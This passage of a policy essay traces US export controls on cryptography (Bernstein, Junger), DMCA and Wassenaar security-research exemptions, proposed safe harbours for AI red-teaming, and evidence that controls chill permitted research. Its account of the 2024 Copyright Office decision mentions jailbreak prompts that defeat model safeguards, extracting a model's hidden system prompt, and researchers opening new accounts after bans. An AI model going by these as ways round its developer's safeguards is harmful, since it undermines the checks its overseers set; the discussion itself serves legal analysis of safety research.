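The federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 it held that source code is speech. His lawyer, Cindy Cohn, then argued that ITAR's definition of software also covered algorithms, the building blocks of mathematics and computer science. In December 1996, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of State*, the court struck down the licensing of encryption software under ITAR. In August 1997 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel reached the same result on the Commerce Department's rules. Patel objected that the rules treated encryption differently from other software under the EAR. She also found that they were aimed at a field of scientific research and discussion, even if many exporters only wanted to sell a product.

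In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court. But the majority stressed that its holding was narrow and that not all software is expressive. The dissenting judge thought that people mostly use source code to control computers, and that the few who use it to communicate could bring their own challenges.

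In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government issued new export rules before that panel heard it. Bernstein challenged the remaining controls, but in 2003 the district court dismissed the case after the government said it would not enforce them against his work.

### Junger

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one to export the encryption software in electronic form. In 1998 a district judge ruled for the government, reasoning that encryption code mainly performs a function and only occasionally expresses ideas.

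The Sixth Circuit reversed this decision in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, even though code is functional, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that code's function matters when a judge decides how much the government may regulate it, and it named intermediate scrutiny as the test. The Commerce Department had changed its rules three months earlier, so the court sent the case back without applying the test.

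Only the weaker of the two appellate rulings, the Sixth Circuit's, therefore still stands. The Supreme Court never had a good opportunity to settle the matter, because each time a case advanced, the government changed the rules that the plaintiff was challenging. Companies and members of Congress were also pressing for those changes, so they were not necessarily a legal tactic.

### The January 2000 rule and what is left of the controls

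On January 14, 2000, the Commerce Department allowed companies to export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review. Anyone could put free source code on the internet without a licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Knowingly sending it to a few embargoed countries remained illegal, but someone who posted code publicly did not have to check who downloaded it.

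The department's BIS loosened the rules further in 2021, when it stopped requiring the notice from people who publish source code that uses standard cryptography. It still requires the notice for non-standard cryptography, meaning secret or proprietary methods. Companies must classify their commercial products, submit some for review and report on others once a year. They also still need a government license for many sales of equipment such as high-capacity network encryption to foreign governments. Almost none of the system that Bernstein fought still applies to academic cryptographers.

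### Why the government gave way

The courts certainly contributed to the new policy, which the government announced in September 1999, four months after it lost in the Ninth Circuit. But fear of losing in court can't explain why the policy also freed finished products. The Ninth Circuit's ruling concerned source code written by scientists, and no appeals court had protected finished products, which ordinary buyers cannot read.

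Commerce better explains why the controls were relaxed. Software companies were losing foreign sales, and online shops and banks needed strong encryption that worked across borders. By 1999, more than 250 members of the House had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. Foreign competition strengthened the companies' case. A George Washington University survey that year found 805 encryption products made outside the United States, in 35 countries. Many were no stronger than the American products that could be exported, but 167 used strong encryption, so foreign buyers could get it without buying from American companies.

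According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the NSA also moved in the mid-1990s from delaying the spread of cryptography to helping American companies protect their networks. The end of the Cold War had changed the Defense Department's mission, and the communications industry had changed too. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recommended relaxing the controls but not abolishing them.

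The distinction between print and disk exposed a weakness in the export controls more than it helped end them. PGP's source code could be printed, taken abroad and scanned, so the controls could not keep a published cipher in the country. But they could still keep strong encryption out of the standard foreign versions of American browsers and office software, and most people never change the standard version.

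The controls may have worked for a time. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners took up the new cryptography much more slowly than he had expected, and that few outside governments wanted it. Weak demand would have helped the NSA even without export rules, and nobody can say how much of the delay the rules caused. The rules also did harm that lasted long after the government relaxed them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak ciphers of the 1990s and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them. Inman has since said that if he could decide again, he would ask how quickly good cryptography could reach the companies that needed it.

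### What would these cases protect today?

American courts have never decided whether the First Amendment protects AI research as a whole, and they probably won't, because the answer depends on the activity:

| Activity | Closest precedent | Likely protection from a US government limit |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an alignment paper | The 1978 Justice Department opinion | Strong |
| Publishing the source code of an experiment | Bernstein and Junger | Considerable, but a court would weigh what the code does |
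| Publishing a model's weights | None that is close | Unsettled |
| Running a large training job | None | Weak |
| Using a company's model | None | Weak, and none if the company itself refuses |

An alignment researcher who posts a paper and its code is in nearly the same position as Bernstein was with Snuffle. If an official had to approve the paper first, the researcher could make all of Bernstein's arguments about discretion, deadlines and access to a court.

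The government's best answer is a case from 1979, when a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. A government that believed a paper could start a runaway cycle of self-improvement would argue that it was as dangerous as the bomb article. But the judge could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, in which Congress had expressly restricted such information. Few AI papers are as directly dangerous as a bomb design, since a reader would also need a great deal of computing power to act on them.

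Running a training job is much further from speech than distributing code is. Karn, Bernstein and Junger all wanted to distribute code, and none of them needed permission to run it at home. A limit on training runs would apply even to a company that published nothing.

Byrne (2026) takes a much broader view of the First Amendment in *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, a response to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for regulated limits on the pace of AI progress. Byrne, a lawyer who represents American companies against foreign internet regulators, argues that developing software is generally protected expression unless the developer intends to commit or assist a crime. He also compares the outside evaluators that Amodei wants inside AI companies to the organisations that pressed social media companies to remove posts.

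This goes further than the cases do. The Ninth Circuit said that not all software is expressive, and the Sixth Circuit allowed the government to regulate code for what it does. Byrne's position is stronger if one thinks of writing software as a step towards speech. The government can't evade the First Amendment by restricting newspapers' ink. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a few large newspapers. A researcher could argue that scientific papers depend on experiments as newspapers depend on ink. But a limit on all large training runs would not single out publishers, and governments already restrict experiments with dangerous germs and radioactive materials without treating the experiments as speech.

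Rozenshtein argued against this view in 2024, saying that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. People write and read source code, while a training process produces weights and only a computer can use them. The Second Circuit's 2001 decision on a program that unlocked DVDs also helps the government. The case concerned an order against posting the program, made under a copyright law with its own exemption for encryption research. The court agreed that the program was speech but upheld the order because it was aimed at what the program did. The State Department had made the same argument to Karn about his disk. Vagle's proposal to put First Amendment safeguards into any licensing of weights would avoid having to decide who is right, but it would make decisions slower.

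The protection for research done by an AI agent is even less clear. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. A scientist who publishes results from an agent's experiments would still be speaking, but it would be hard to argue that the agent was exercising anyone's freedom of speech when it ran them.

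The First Amendment could also complicate a safety exemption. Courts are most suspicious of rules that treat speech differently based on its subject, and Patel objected to the encryption rules partly because they singled out one kind of software. A law that required researchers to get approval for capability papers but not alignment papers would discriminate by subject, so the exemption might help a challenger overturn the law. Exempting safety research from a limit on training runs would carry much less legal risk, because the law would distinguish between kinds of experiments rather than kinds of speech.

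## How have exemptions for good-faith security research worked?

Exemptions for good-faith security research have worked best when they named the permitted activity and did not make researchers ask permission first. They have worked badly when they depended on a researcher's credentials, on factors a judge would weigh afterwards, or on technical definitions that described attack and defence equally well.

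US copyright law bans breaking digital locks, but since 1998 it has exempted some researchers who look for flaws in them. A 2013 international export control aimed at spyware also covered tools used to defend computers, so governments spent years revising it. These exemptions depend on the protective purpose of the work, as an exemption for AI safety research would.

### The encryption-research exemption of 1998

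Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it illegal to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Computer programs are copyrighted works too, so the ban covers locks on the software in cars, phones and pacemakers.

Congress disagreed about whether this would harm research. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Joint Study of Section 1201(g) of The Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, the Senate Judiciary Committee thought legitimate researchers had nothing to fear. The House Commerce Committee was less sure. Many flaws appear only when someone puts an encryption system to use, so researchers have to test real products, and the committee wanted them to find the flaws before criminals did. It added an exemption, section 1201(g), for people who identify and analyse flaws in encryption in order to advance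 knowledge or help develop products. A researcher qualifies only by meeting four conditions:

- the researcher obtained the encrypted copy lawfully;
- the research requires breaking the protection;
- the researcher made a good-faith effort to get permission beforehand;
- breaking the protection does not infringe copyright or violate another law.

A judge must also consider whether the researcher is studying, working, trained or experienced in encryption, whether they spread the results in a way that advances knowledge or helps people infringe copyright, and whether, and when, they notified the copyright owner of the findings. The committee hoped these factors would help judges recognise a hacker who "seeks to cloak his activities with this defense".

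When the Copyright Office asked for comments in 1999, it received 13. Some pointed out that many cryptographers are self-taught and learn from each other online, so a test of training or employment could exclude people who find real flaws. One objected that publishing a flaw can both advance knowledge and help infringers. Others did not know whom to ask for permission, or what purpose asking served, since a researcher could go ahead even if refused. Nobody identified actual harm to research, but that shows little, because the ban on circumvention did not take effect until October 2000.

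The conditions helped a judge reject one weak claim, but it was harder to assure genuine researchers that they were safe. Film studios sued several people for posting a program that unscrambled DVDs, in the dispute that later led to the Second Circuit's decision on code as speech. The defendants invoked the exemption, but in February 2000 the judge saw no sign that they had sought permission from the copyright owners or shared results with them, and ordered them to take the program down.

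### The Felten case

In September 2000, an industry group, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), invited the public to try to defeat its protections for digital music. Most were watermarks, inaudible marks in a recording that a device checks to determine whether it may play or copy the music. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues reported that they had defeated the watermarks. They gave up the prize money to avoid having to keep their methods secret, and wrote a paper for a conference in Pittsburgh.

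On April 9, 2001, a lawyer for the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) warned Felten's team that publishing its paper could lead to legal action under the DMCA (Oppenheim, 2001, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*). The letter also went to Princeton officials and to the Navy, where one of the conference's organisers worked. On April 26, Felten (2001) told the conference that the team would not present the paper, although the reviewers had "enthusiastically recommended" it.

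The researchers then sued for a ruling that they could publish. Their brief from the EFF (2001), the digital rights group that represented them, describes many hours spent dealing with the threat. They presented an improved version of the paper at another conference that August. A federal judge in New Jersey dismissed the lawsuit in November. According to EFF's *Felten v RIAA*, the team did not appeal because the government and the recording industry had assured it that the threats would not be repeated. No court decided whether the exemption covered the paper.

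Felten's credentials were excellent, and the industry had invited the attack. But the exemption in section 1201(g) covers encryption research, and a watermark does not encrypt the music. The DMCA also bans distributing tools for circumvention, and the RIAA could argue that a detailed paper was such a tool. The exemption lets researchers share tools that defeat access controls, but not tools that defeat controls on copying. Felten had good answers to some of these objections, but he could have used them only as a defence in court.

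### The broader exemptions since 2015

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Copyright Office. In 2015, researchers asked for an exemption for security research on all software. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued that the exemptions written into the law were too unclear and too narrow, and that the risk of liability would substantially discourage research.

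The office agreed that the built-in exemptions were inadequate, but the federal agencies responsible for transport, the environment and medicines had serious reservations. The Department of Transportation feared that outside researchers might not understand how their work could affect a car's safety. The office therefore limited the exemption to consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles and implantable medical devices that no patient was using or would use (Federal Register, 2015). It also delayed the exemption for a year, except for voting machines, to give other agencies time to respond.

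Within those limits, the exemption was much simpler than section 1201(g). It covered "good-faith testing, investigation and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability" on a device the researcher had lawfully acquired. Researchers had to work in a controlled environment designed to avoid harm and to use what they learned primarily to improve security or safety. They did not need particular qualifications or the copyright owner's permission.

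Opponents wanted researchers to warn the manufacturer before publishing, so that it could fix the flaw before criminals learned of it. The office supported responsible disclosure but did not write a disclosure procedure into the rule, because opinions on the right one were so divided.

In 2017, Felten and Halderman petitioned to widen the exemption. The following year, the office removed the list of devices because researchers had described many projects that the list prevented. The office also deleted the word "controlled", which researchers found ambiguous. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported many of the requested changes (Federal Register, 2018).

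One condition caused trouble until 2021. A researcher who broke any other law lost the exemption, so a minor offence could also become a DMCA violation. Rapid7 (2021), a security company that had campaigned against the condition, reports that the office replaced it with a reminder that other laws may still apply. The rules changed as follows:

| Condition | 1998 (encryption) | 2015 (security) | 2018 | 2021 |
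|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | A factor | None | None | None |
| Permission | Good-faith effort to get the copyright owner's | None for a lawfully acquired device | Operator's permission for systems the researcher cannot acquire | As in 2018 |
| Notice to the owner | A factor | None | None | None |
| What researchers may test | Encryption on copyrighted works | Software on listed devices | All software | All software |
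| Breaking another law | Ends the exemption | Ends the exemption | Ends the exemption | Does not end it |

In May 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The department took its definition of such research from the exemption.

The Copyright Office has widened the exemption twice and renewed it in 2024, despite the fears raised in 2015. That is moderately good evidence that an exemption can work without requiring credentials or prior permission. It doesn't show that nobody has misused the exemption, since misuse would seldom be reported to the office. The exemption covers only circumvention itself, so a researcher who gives someone else a circumvention tool still has to consider the separate ban on distributing such tools.

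### Why the office refused an exemption for AI research

In the 2024 round, the office considered an exemption for research on generative AI. The original petition concerned bias. A group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for security researchers, asked for the exemption to cover much more, including research on sexual, infringing and otherwise harmful outputs. The council first called this "AI alignment research" and then switched to "trustworthiness", which the academics considered a broader and more common term.

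Opponents complained that the exemption would apply to almost any computer. The organisations that license DVD and Blu-ray encryption worried about disc players with AI inside them. The office responded by considering only generative AI that companies offer over the internet, because all the evidence of obstacles concerned such services.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. It recommended a refusal because it did not think that section 1201 was what stood in the researchers' way. They had described three barriers, and the office examined each one:

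- **Accounts.** Companies suspend researchers who break their terms of service, and some researchers open new accounts. Most courts that have considered the question do not treat the use of a valid password as circumvention, even without authorisation.
- **Rate limits.** Companies restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. A program that waits before trying again is complying with the limit.
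- **Safeguards.** A jailbreak prompt may defeat the purpose of a model's safeguards, but the system processes it like any other prompt. The office did not think the safeguards controlled access to a copyrighted work in the first place.

The evidence that section 1201 had harmed research was also thin. One team had left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions. Midjourney, an image generator, banned a researcher who was testing it for plagiarism, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project. These cases show that companies can obstruct research, but neither the team nor the researcher blamed section 1201. The office found no specific example of anyone abandoning a project because of it.

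NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the request. It agreed with the office about accounts and rate limits, but thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer, could count as circumvention. It also gave more weight than the office did to researchers' statements that they feared liability.

The office was also cautious because an unnecessary exemption might imply that everyone outside it was breaking the law, so the refusal partly helped the researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Hacking Policy Council was pleased with the clarification that common research methods do not violate section 1201. That clarification is useful but limited, because the office judged only the methods described to it and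 a court could disagree.

NTIA had also suggested reading the existing security exemption to cover some AI research. The office declined, noting that this would probably not help. The exemption applies to a device the researcher has lawfully acquired or a system whose operator has agreed. A chatbot subscriber never receives the model, unlike a car buyer, who can test the car's software at home. The office had "significant reservations" about letting researchers use a company's servers against its wishes, partly because running the models costs the company money. Open-weight models do not raise this problem, and the academics' evidence showed that independent testing was concentrated on Meta's models, which researchers could download and run themselves.

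### How an export control on spyware covered defensive tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement through which governments coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013, its 41 members added controls related to "intrusion software". Journalists and human rights groups had reported that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

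The definition has two parts. The software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protections. It must also extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside.

The second option describes the way many exploits work. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. An attacker can use one to install spyware, but a researcher may write the same code to prove to a manufacturer that the flaw is real. The definition was technically accurate, but it described a method that both attackers and defenders use.

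Wassenaar's members controlled products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The controls covered some penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them. They could also cover a detailed explanation of how to exploit a flaw, which is often the most useful part of a report to the manufacturer. The members excluded a few kinds of tool by name, including debuggers and reverse-engineering software, but not the reporting of flaws.

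In May 2015, BIS proposed a US version that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. BIS would normally have refused licences for products that included or supported zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the manufacturer has not yet fixed. A researcher who reports a newly discovered flaw is usually describing one that is still unfixed.

BIS received nearly 300 comments. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss vulnerabilities with colleagues and outside researchers in many countries. The exemption for published information also created a perverse incentive, because a researcher could post an exploit publicly without a licence but might need one to send it privately to the foreign company that could fix the flaw.

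BIS did not adopt the proposal, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to change the control. They agreed on the main changes in December 2017. The technology controls would no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure", meaning the exchange of information about a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, or to "cyber incident response", meaning the same kind of exchange about an attack that has already happened. The software control had covered anything that operates or communicates with intrusion software. The members narrowed it to products for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and excluded ordinary software updates.

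These exclusions depend on what people are doing and with whom. For example, the same exploit can be exempt when a researcher sends it to the manufacturer but controlled when a broker sells it to a spy agency.

BIS published its own rule in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. A licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports allows most sales and exchanges without a licence application. It excludes embargoed countries and many sales to the governments of countries that raise security concerns, such as China and Russia. Sales to some private buyers in those countries also need a licence, unless the exchange is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Exporters can't use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without the system owner's authorisation.

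The rule still requires some people to investigate their contacts. Microsoft objected that companies would have to find out whether a foreign researcher was acting for a government, which could slow work on urgent flaws. BIS kept the restriction because it worried about governments that recruit private hackers.

The control's record against spyware is mixed. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general export licence, then revoked it in 2016 after leaked documents exposed its customers. In November 2021, the United States added the Israeli spyware company NSO Group to a list of companies that Americans may not supply without a licence. Naming a company requires evidence about its conduct, but not a definition that could also cover antivirus engineers.

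### Which tests worked?

The drafters of 1998 tried to identify good researchers, and those of 2013 tried to identify bad programs. In both cases, later officials did better by describing an activity, such as testing a device for flaws or reporting a flaw to someone who can fix it. Researchers can check such a description before they start work. Under Section 1201(g), they have to guess how a judge will later weigh the facts, and anyone who sends them a threatening letter can exploit that uncertainty.

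Requiring prior permission works particularly badly when whoever grants it may be embarrassed by the results. A carmaker whose cars have a dangerous flaw has an obvious reason to refuse. Under the 2015 exemption, researchers no longer needed the manufacturer's permission to study cars they had bought. Wassenaar's members likewise stopped requiring a government licence to report a flaw, where even a quick approval might have come too late.

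Activity tests still depend partly on purpose. The DMCA exemption applies only to work done "solely" for good-faith research, and the export exception depends on what the exporter knows about the buyer. But these tests have the advantage that security research usually ends with a report or a repair, which an outsider can recognise, and that the manufacturer is an obvious recipient.

The correction process also mattered. Every three years, researchers brought examples to the Copyright Office, which could use them to change one condition at a time. Wassenaar works by consensus, so the United States had to persuade 40 other governments before it could fix a definition it had helped to adopt. The United States did not have a working rule until more than eight years after the original agreement.

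### Safe harbours for AI researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who follow certain rules. In March 2024, MIT doctoral student Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two such promises to independent researchers, and hundreds of people signed a letter in support.

The first promise, a legal one, is that a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith, protect users' privacy and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Several companies already offered this for conventional security research, but not for tests of bias or other harmful behaviour. The second promise, a technical one, is that the company would not suspend researchers' accounts for such tests. The researchers warned that legal protection would not prevent suspensions, and the U.S. Copyright Office cited that warning when it refused their exemption.

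The technical promise is harder to keep. A company that sees hundreds of requests for malware cannot easily tell whether they come from a researcher or a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. Vetting again favors people with credentials and risks excluding those who are self-taught. It would still improve on section 1201(g), because researchers would know whether they qualified before they began, and the company being tested would not decide alone.

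The most detailed commitment companies have adopted is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused to. For the most capable models, signatories promise to give enough outside evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or publications. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days.

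These conditions describe conduct, as the better security exemptions do. But companies choose the evaluators using criteria they publish themselves, so someone who tests a model through an ordinary account may not be protected. The code also covers only evaluating a company's own models, not using those models as tools for other research.

HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it treat good-faith testing as authorised and agree not to take legal action over it. Adoption is voluntary, and the promise binds only the companies that make it. Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives much deeper access than the safe harbour does, but only to one chosen team.

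The government gives American researchers less protection. The Justice Department's 2022 policy covers research on security flaws, and it is unclear whether a model's biased or deceptive answers count as such flaws. The policy also restrains only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue. The current DMCA exemptions last until October 2027, and the Copyright Office has invited AI researchers to apply again with better evidence. Even if they succeed, companies could still close the researchers' accounts.

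## How much permitted research did these controls discourage?

Nobody knows how much permitted research these controls discouraged, because few people record the projects they give up. Counts and surveys suggest that the controls made some research slower and more expensive, and that universities turned down a few contracts. The evidence that the controls drove people out of a field or the country is weaker. Open research on both cryptography and dangerous pathogens grew while the controls were in force.

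Controls can discourage permitted research in four ways:

- uncertainty about scope, when researchers can't tell whether a rule covers their project;
- compliance cost, when they know they may go ahead but the paperwork, security or waiting uses up their time and money;
- institutional over-caution, when a university, company or funding agency restricts more than the rule requires;
- departure, when people leave the field or the country.

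Uncertainty about the rule and the cost of guards need different remedies. A clearer rule would reduce the uncertainty but wouldn't help a laboratory that can't afford the guards.

### What a convincing study would compare

Unusually, there is a count of the papers withdrawn from the 1982 symposium in San Diego, but only because the speakers had already submitted them. The safety researchers who became reluctant to use Fable 5 in June 2026 had made no such submissions, so nobody can count the experiments they decided not to run.

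A survey can ask researchers whether a rule led them to drop a project, but those the rule hurt are more likely to answer, and some may report projects they only considered dropping. Publication counts reflect what researchers did, but they also change with funding, new methods and fashion, and they miss research that continues in secret. According to the National Academies, when the NSA objected to grant proposals by Adleman and Rivest in 1980, it suggested that both contact the agency directly about funding. If they had accepted NSA money and worked in secret, fewer papers would have been published even though the research continued.

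A convincing study would follow two similar groups of researchers, one doing permitted work on topics close to those a new rule restricts and the other working on topics too distant for the rule to affect. It would record what both groups proposed and published for several years before and after the rule. If the first group's permitted work fell relative to the second group's work, and funding didn't explain the difference, the rule would be the likely cause. The comparison could still overstate the total loss, because a researcher who moved from the first group to the second would lower one group's output and raise the other's.

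### Restrictive clauses in research contracts

The university associations AAU and COGR came closest to counting lost projects. They asked 20 universities to report federal awards whose terms restricted publication or the participation of foreigners, including awards that came through companies. NSDD-189 was supposed to keep such terms out of unclassified fundamental research. The associations delivered *Restrictions on Research Awards* to the White House in April 2004. It covers about six months from August 2003. Their *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008) surveys the same universities for the second half of 2007.

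| What happened to the clause | 2003–04 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| University accepted it as written | 40 | 38 |
| The two sides agreed on other wording | 60 | 84 |
| University refused the award | 15 | 16 |
| Still under negotiation, or other | 23 | 42 |
| Total | 138 | 180 |

Universities refused the award in 13% of the disputes that had ended in the first survey and 12% in the second. These refusals are among the few documented cases of universities giving up research because of such restrictions. Slightly fewer projects may have been lost than these figures suggest, because the second survey sometimes recorded clauses from the same award separately. Another university or a company may have done the work instead.

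Neither survey counted all the awards the universities received, so nobody can calculate what share had such clauses. The increase from 138 to 180 is weak evidence that the clauses were becoming more common. Publication restrictions fell from 105 to 91, and almost all of the increase came from types of clause that had hardly appeared in the first survey, such as general warnings about export controls. COGR and AAU acknowledge that the universities may have become better at spotting and reporting these clauses.

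There is a little evidence from before 2001. According to Brickley's *Contract conflicts*, Duke University used to see about one government contract a year that required scientists to submit manuscripts for review. Duke reported 5 restrictive clauses to the first survey and 15 to the second. The difference is too large to dismiss, although the figures are not directly comparable because the surveys covered more kinds of restriction than manuscript review.

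Much of this was over-caution by institutions. Of the 180 clauses in the second survey, 118 originally came from the Defense Department, and 88 of those reached the universities through companies. The most common clause required a contracting officer's approval before anyone released unclassified information about the project, and contractors had to include a similar rule in their subcontracts. A company that copied the clause was complying with it, even if the university's part of the project was fundamental research. COGR and AAU also describe high turnover and uneven knowledge of the rules among contracting officers, some of whom added restrictions to protect themselves.

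In one case, a university had worked for a year under terms it had negotiated with a company when the company told it that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted every publication to carry a warning that it might contain export-controlled information. In another case, a State Department grant had a confidentiality clause almost identical to one a federal court had found unconstitutional in 1991. The university got the clause changed, but only because someone there read the contract carefully and objected.

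The surveys also show uncertainty about what the rules covered, even among people whose job was to understand them. One standard DARPA clause required approval for publications but exempted fundamental research, and left the university to decide whether its project qualified. The 20 universities disagreed about whether this clause was a problem, and some rejected wording that others thought they could accept.

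Accepting a clause could also restrict or delay research. Many of the acceptances came from a few universities with secure facilities and plans for controlling access, and in several cases the terms kept graduate students off the project. In the first survey, 55 of the 74 disputes with a recorded length took more than a month. One university spent seven months negotiating the right to publish, and the Defense Department then insisted that no foreigners work on the project. Disputes in the second survey lasted an average of 67 days.

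In June 2008, the Defense Department issued a memorandum reaffirming NSDD-189. AAU says the survey helped prompt the memorandum. The department gave much the same instruction again in 2010, which suggests that not everyone had followed the first one.

These large universities had lawyers, could cite a presidential directive, and could settle many disputes without publicity. Harvard's research office told The Harvard Crimson (1984) that it had negotiated most such cases "in a very quiet way". A small nonprofit that received the same clause would probably have had less success.

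### Foreign students and deemed exports

There is much less evidence on deemed exports. AIP reported that many comments on the 2005 proposal to widen the rule predicted a "chilling effect" on research. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal, so nobody could test the prediction.

GAO, the audit agency of Congress, later visited nine universities and found that seven had export compliance practices that generally matched official guidance. This shows how seriously the universities took the rules, but it doesn't show which projects they closed to foreign students. A separate GAO report counted about 723,000 Chinese nationals in graduate-level science and engineering programmes between 2016 and 2020. The rules did not keep Chinese students out of American universities, although a student may be able to enrol in a department but not join a particular laboratory.

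### Compliance costs in pathogen research

A better measurement comes from biosecurity, although the rules in this comparison are not export controls. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress passed two laws that tightened control of "select agents", which are listed pathogens and toxins that terrorists might use. Laboratories had to register, guard their samples and get security clearance for anyone who handled them.

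Dias and colleagues (2010) compared publications on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, both on the list, with those on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) gives the number of papers per million dollars of US research funding. The last two columns show what those figures imply about the cost of a paper.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by | After allowing for *Klebsiella* |
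|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 | – |

Papers on the uncontrolled bacterium also became more expensive, so the laws can't explain the whole increase in cost. The remaining increase is large for anthrax and modest for Ebola.

Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, objects that other things were also changing. The study did not account for the type of research scientists were doing, and animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive. Universities also expected scientists to charge more of their salaries to grants. Morse worked for the Centers for Disease Control and had helped design the first select-agent rules, and so had reason to defend them, but the objections are sound. Government funding for this research also grew rapidly after 2001. Some of it probably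 went to new laboratories and beginners, who take years to publish much, which would have lowered the number of papers per dollar even without new rules.

Interviews make it more plausible that compliance explains part of the increase. Casman, who led the study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that scientists complained of having to record the exact volume of a sample even when they moved it between containers in the same laboratory. Some said their work took twice as long, and that research money was paying for guards, walls and cameras. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, needed about a month to get clearance for the most secure laboratory in 1998. By 2010, newcomers were waiting six to nine months just to train in a less secure one. The Army had added its own rules, so Congress was not responsible for the whole delay.

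Researchers described the same kind of burden in earlier surveys. According to Morse, in 2004 and 2005 about 40% of select-agent researchers said they had used research funds for required security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate.

But the number of papers published in the field each year rose, more institutions took part, and new authors arrived. Many of the newcomers soon left, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. At least two prominent scientists announced that they would give up select-agent research rather than meet the legal requirements.

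Dias and colleagues found that collaboration between American and foreign scientists declined in anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria, even though the laws on possession should have affected that research least. Scientists or their universities may have been avoiding foreign partners because the subject sounded dangerous, but the study counted joint papers and could not establish the reason. Collaboration on Ebola grew over the same period, so the laws did not have this effect everywhere.

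### Fear and departure after the China Initiative

The second comparison case is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to stop economic espionage. Many of its academic cases concerned researchers accused of not disclosing Chinese connections in grant applications. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, report that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against about two dozen. Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021, and his laboratory closed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later.

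Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. In the survey, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more.

Of the 445 respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66% worried that working with Chinese researchers would put them under suspicion. These scientists could lawfully apply for grants and, in general, work with Chinese colleagues, but they were unsure they could do so without getting into trouble. Many pathogen researchers in a survey that Morse cites similarly feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

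The percentages are probably too high. An advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, distributed the survey through its members and professional associations. People who felt the initiative had harmed them had more reason to respond, and respondents knew the survey's purpose. Xie and colleagues warn that both problems would exaggerate the effect, though two other surveys gave similar results.

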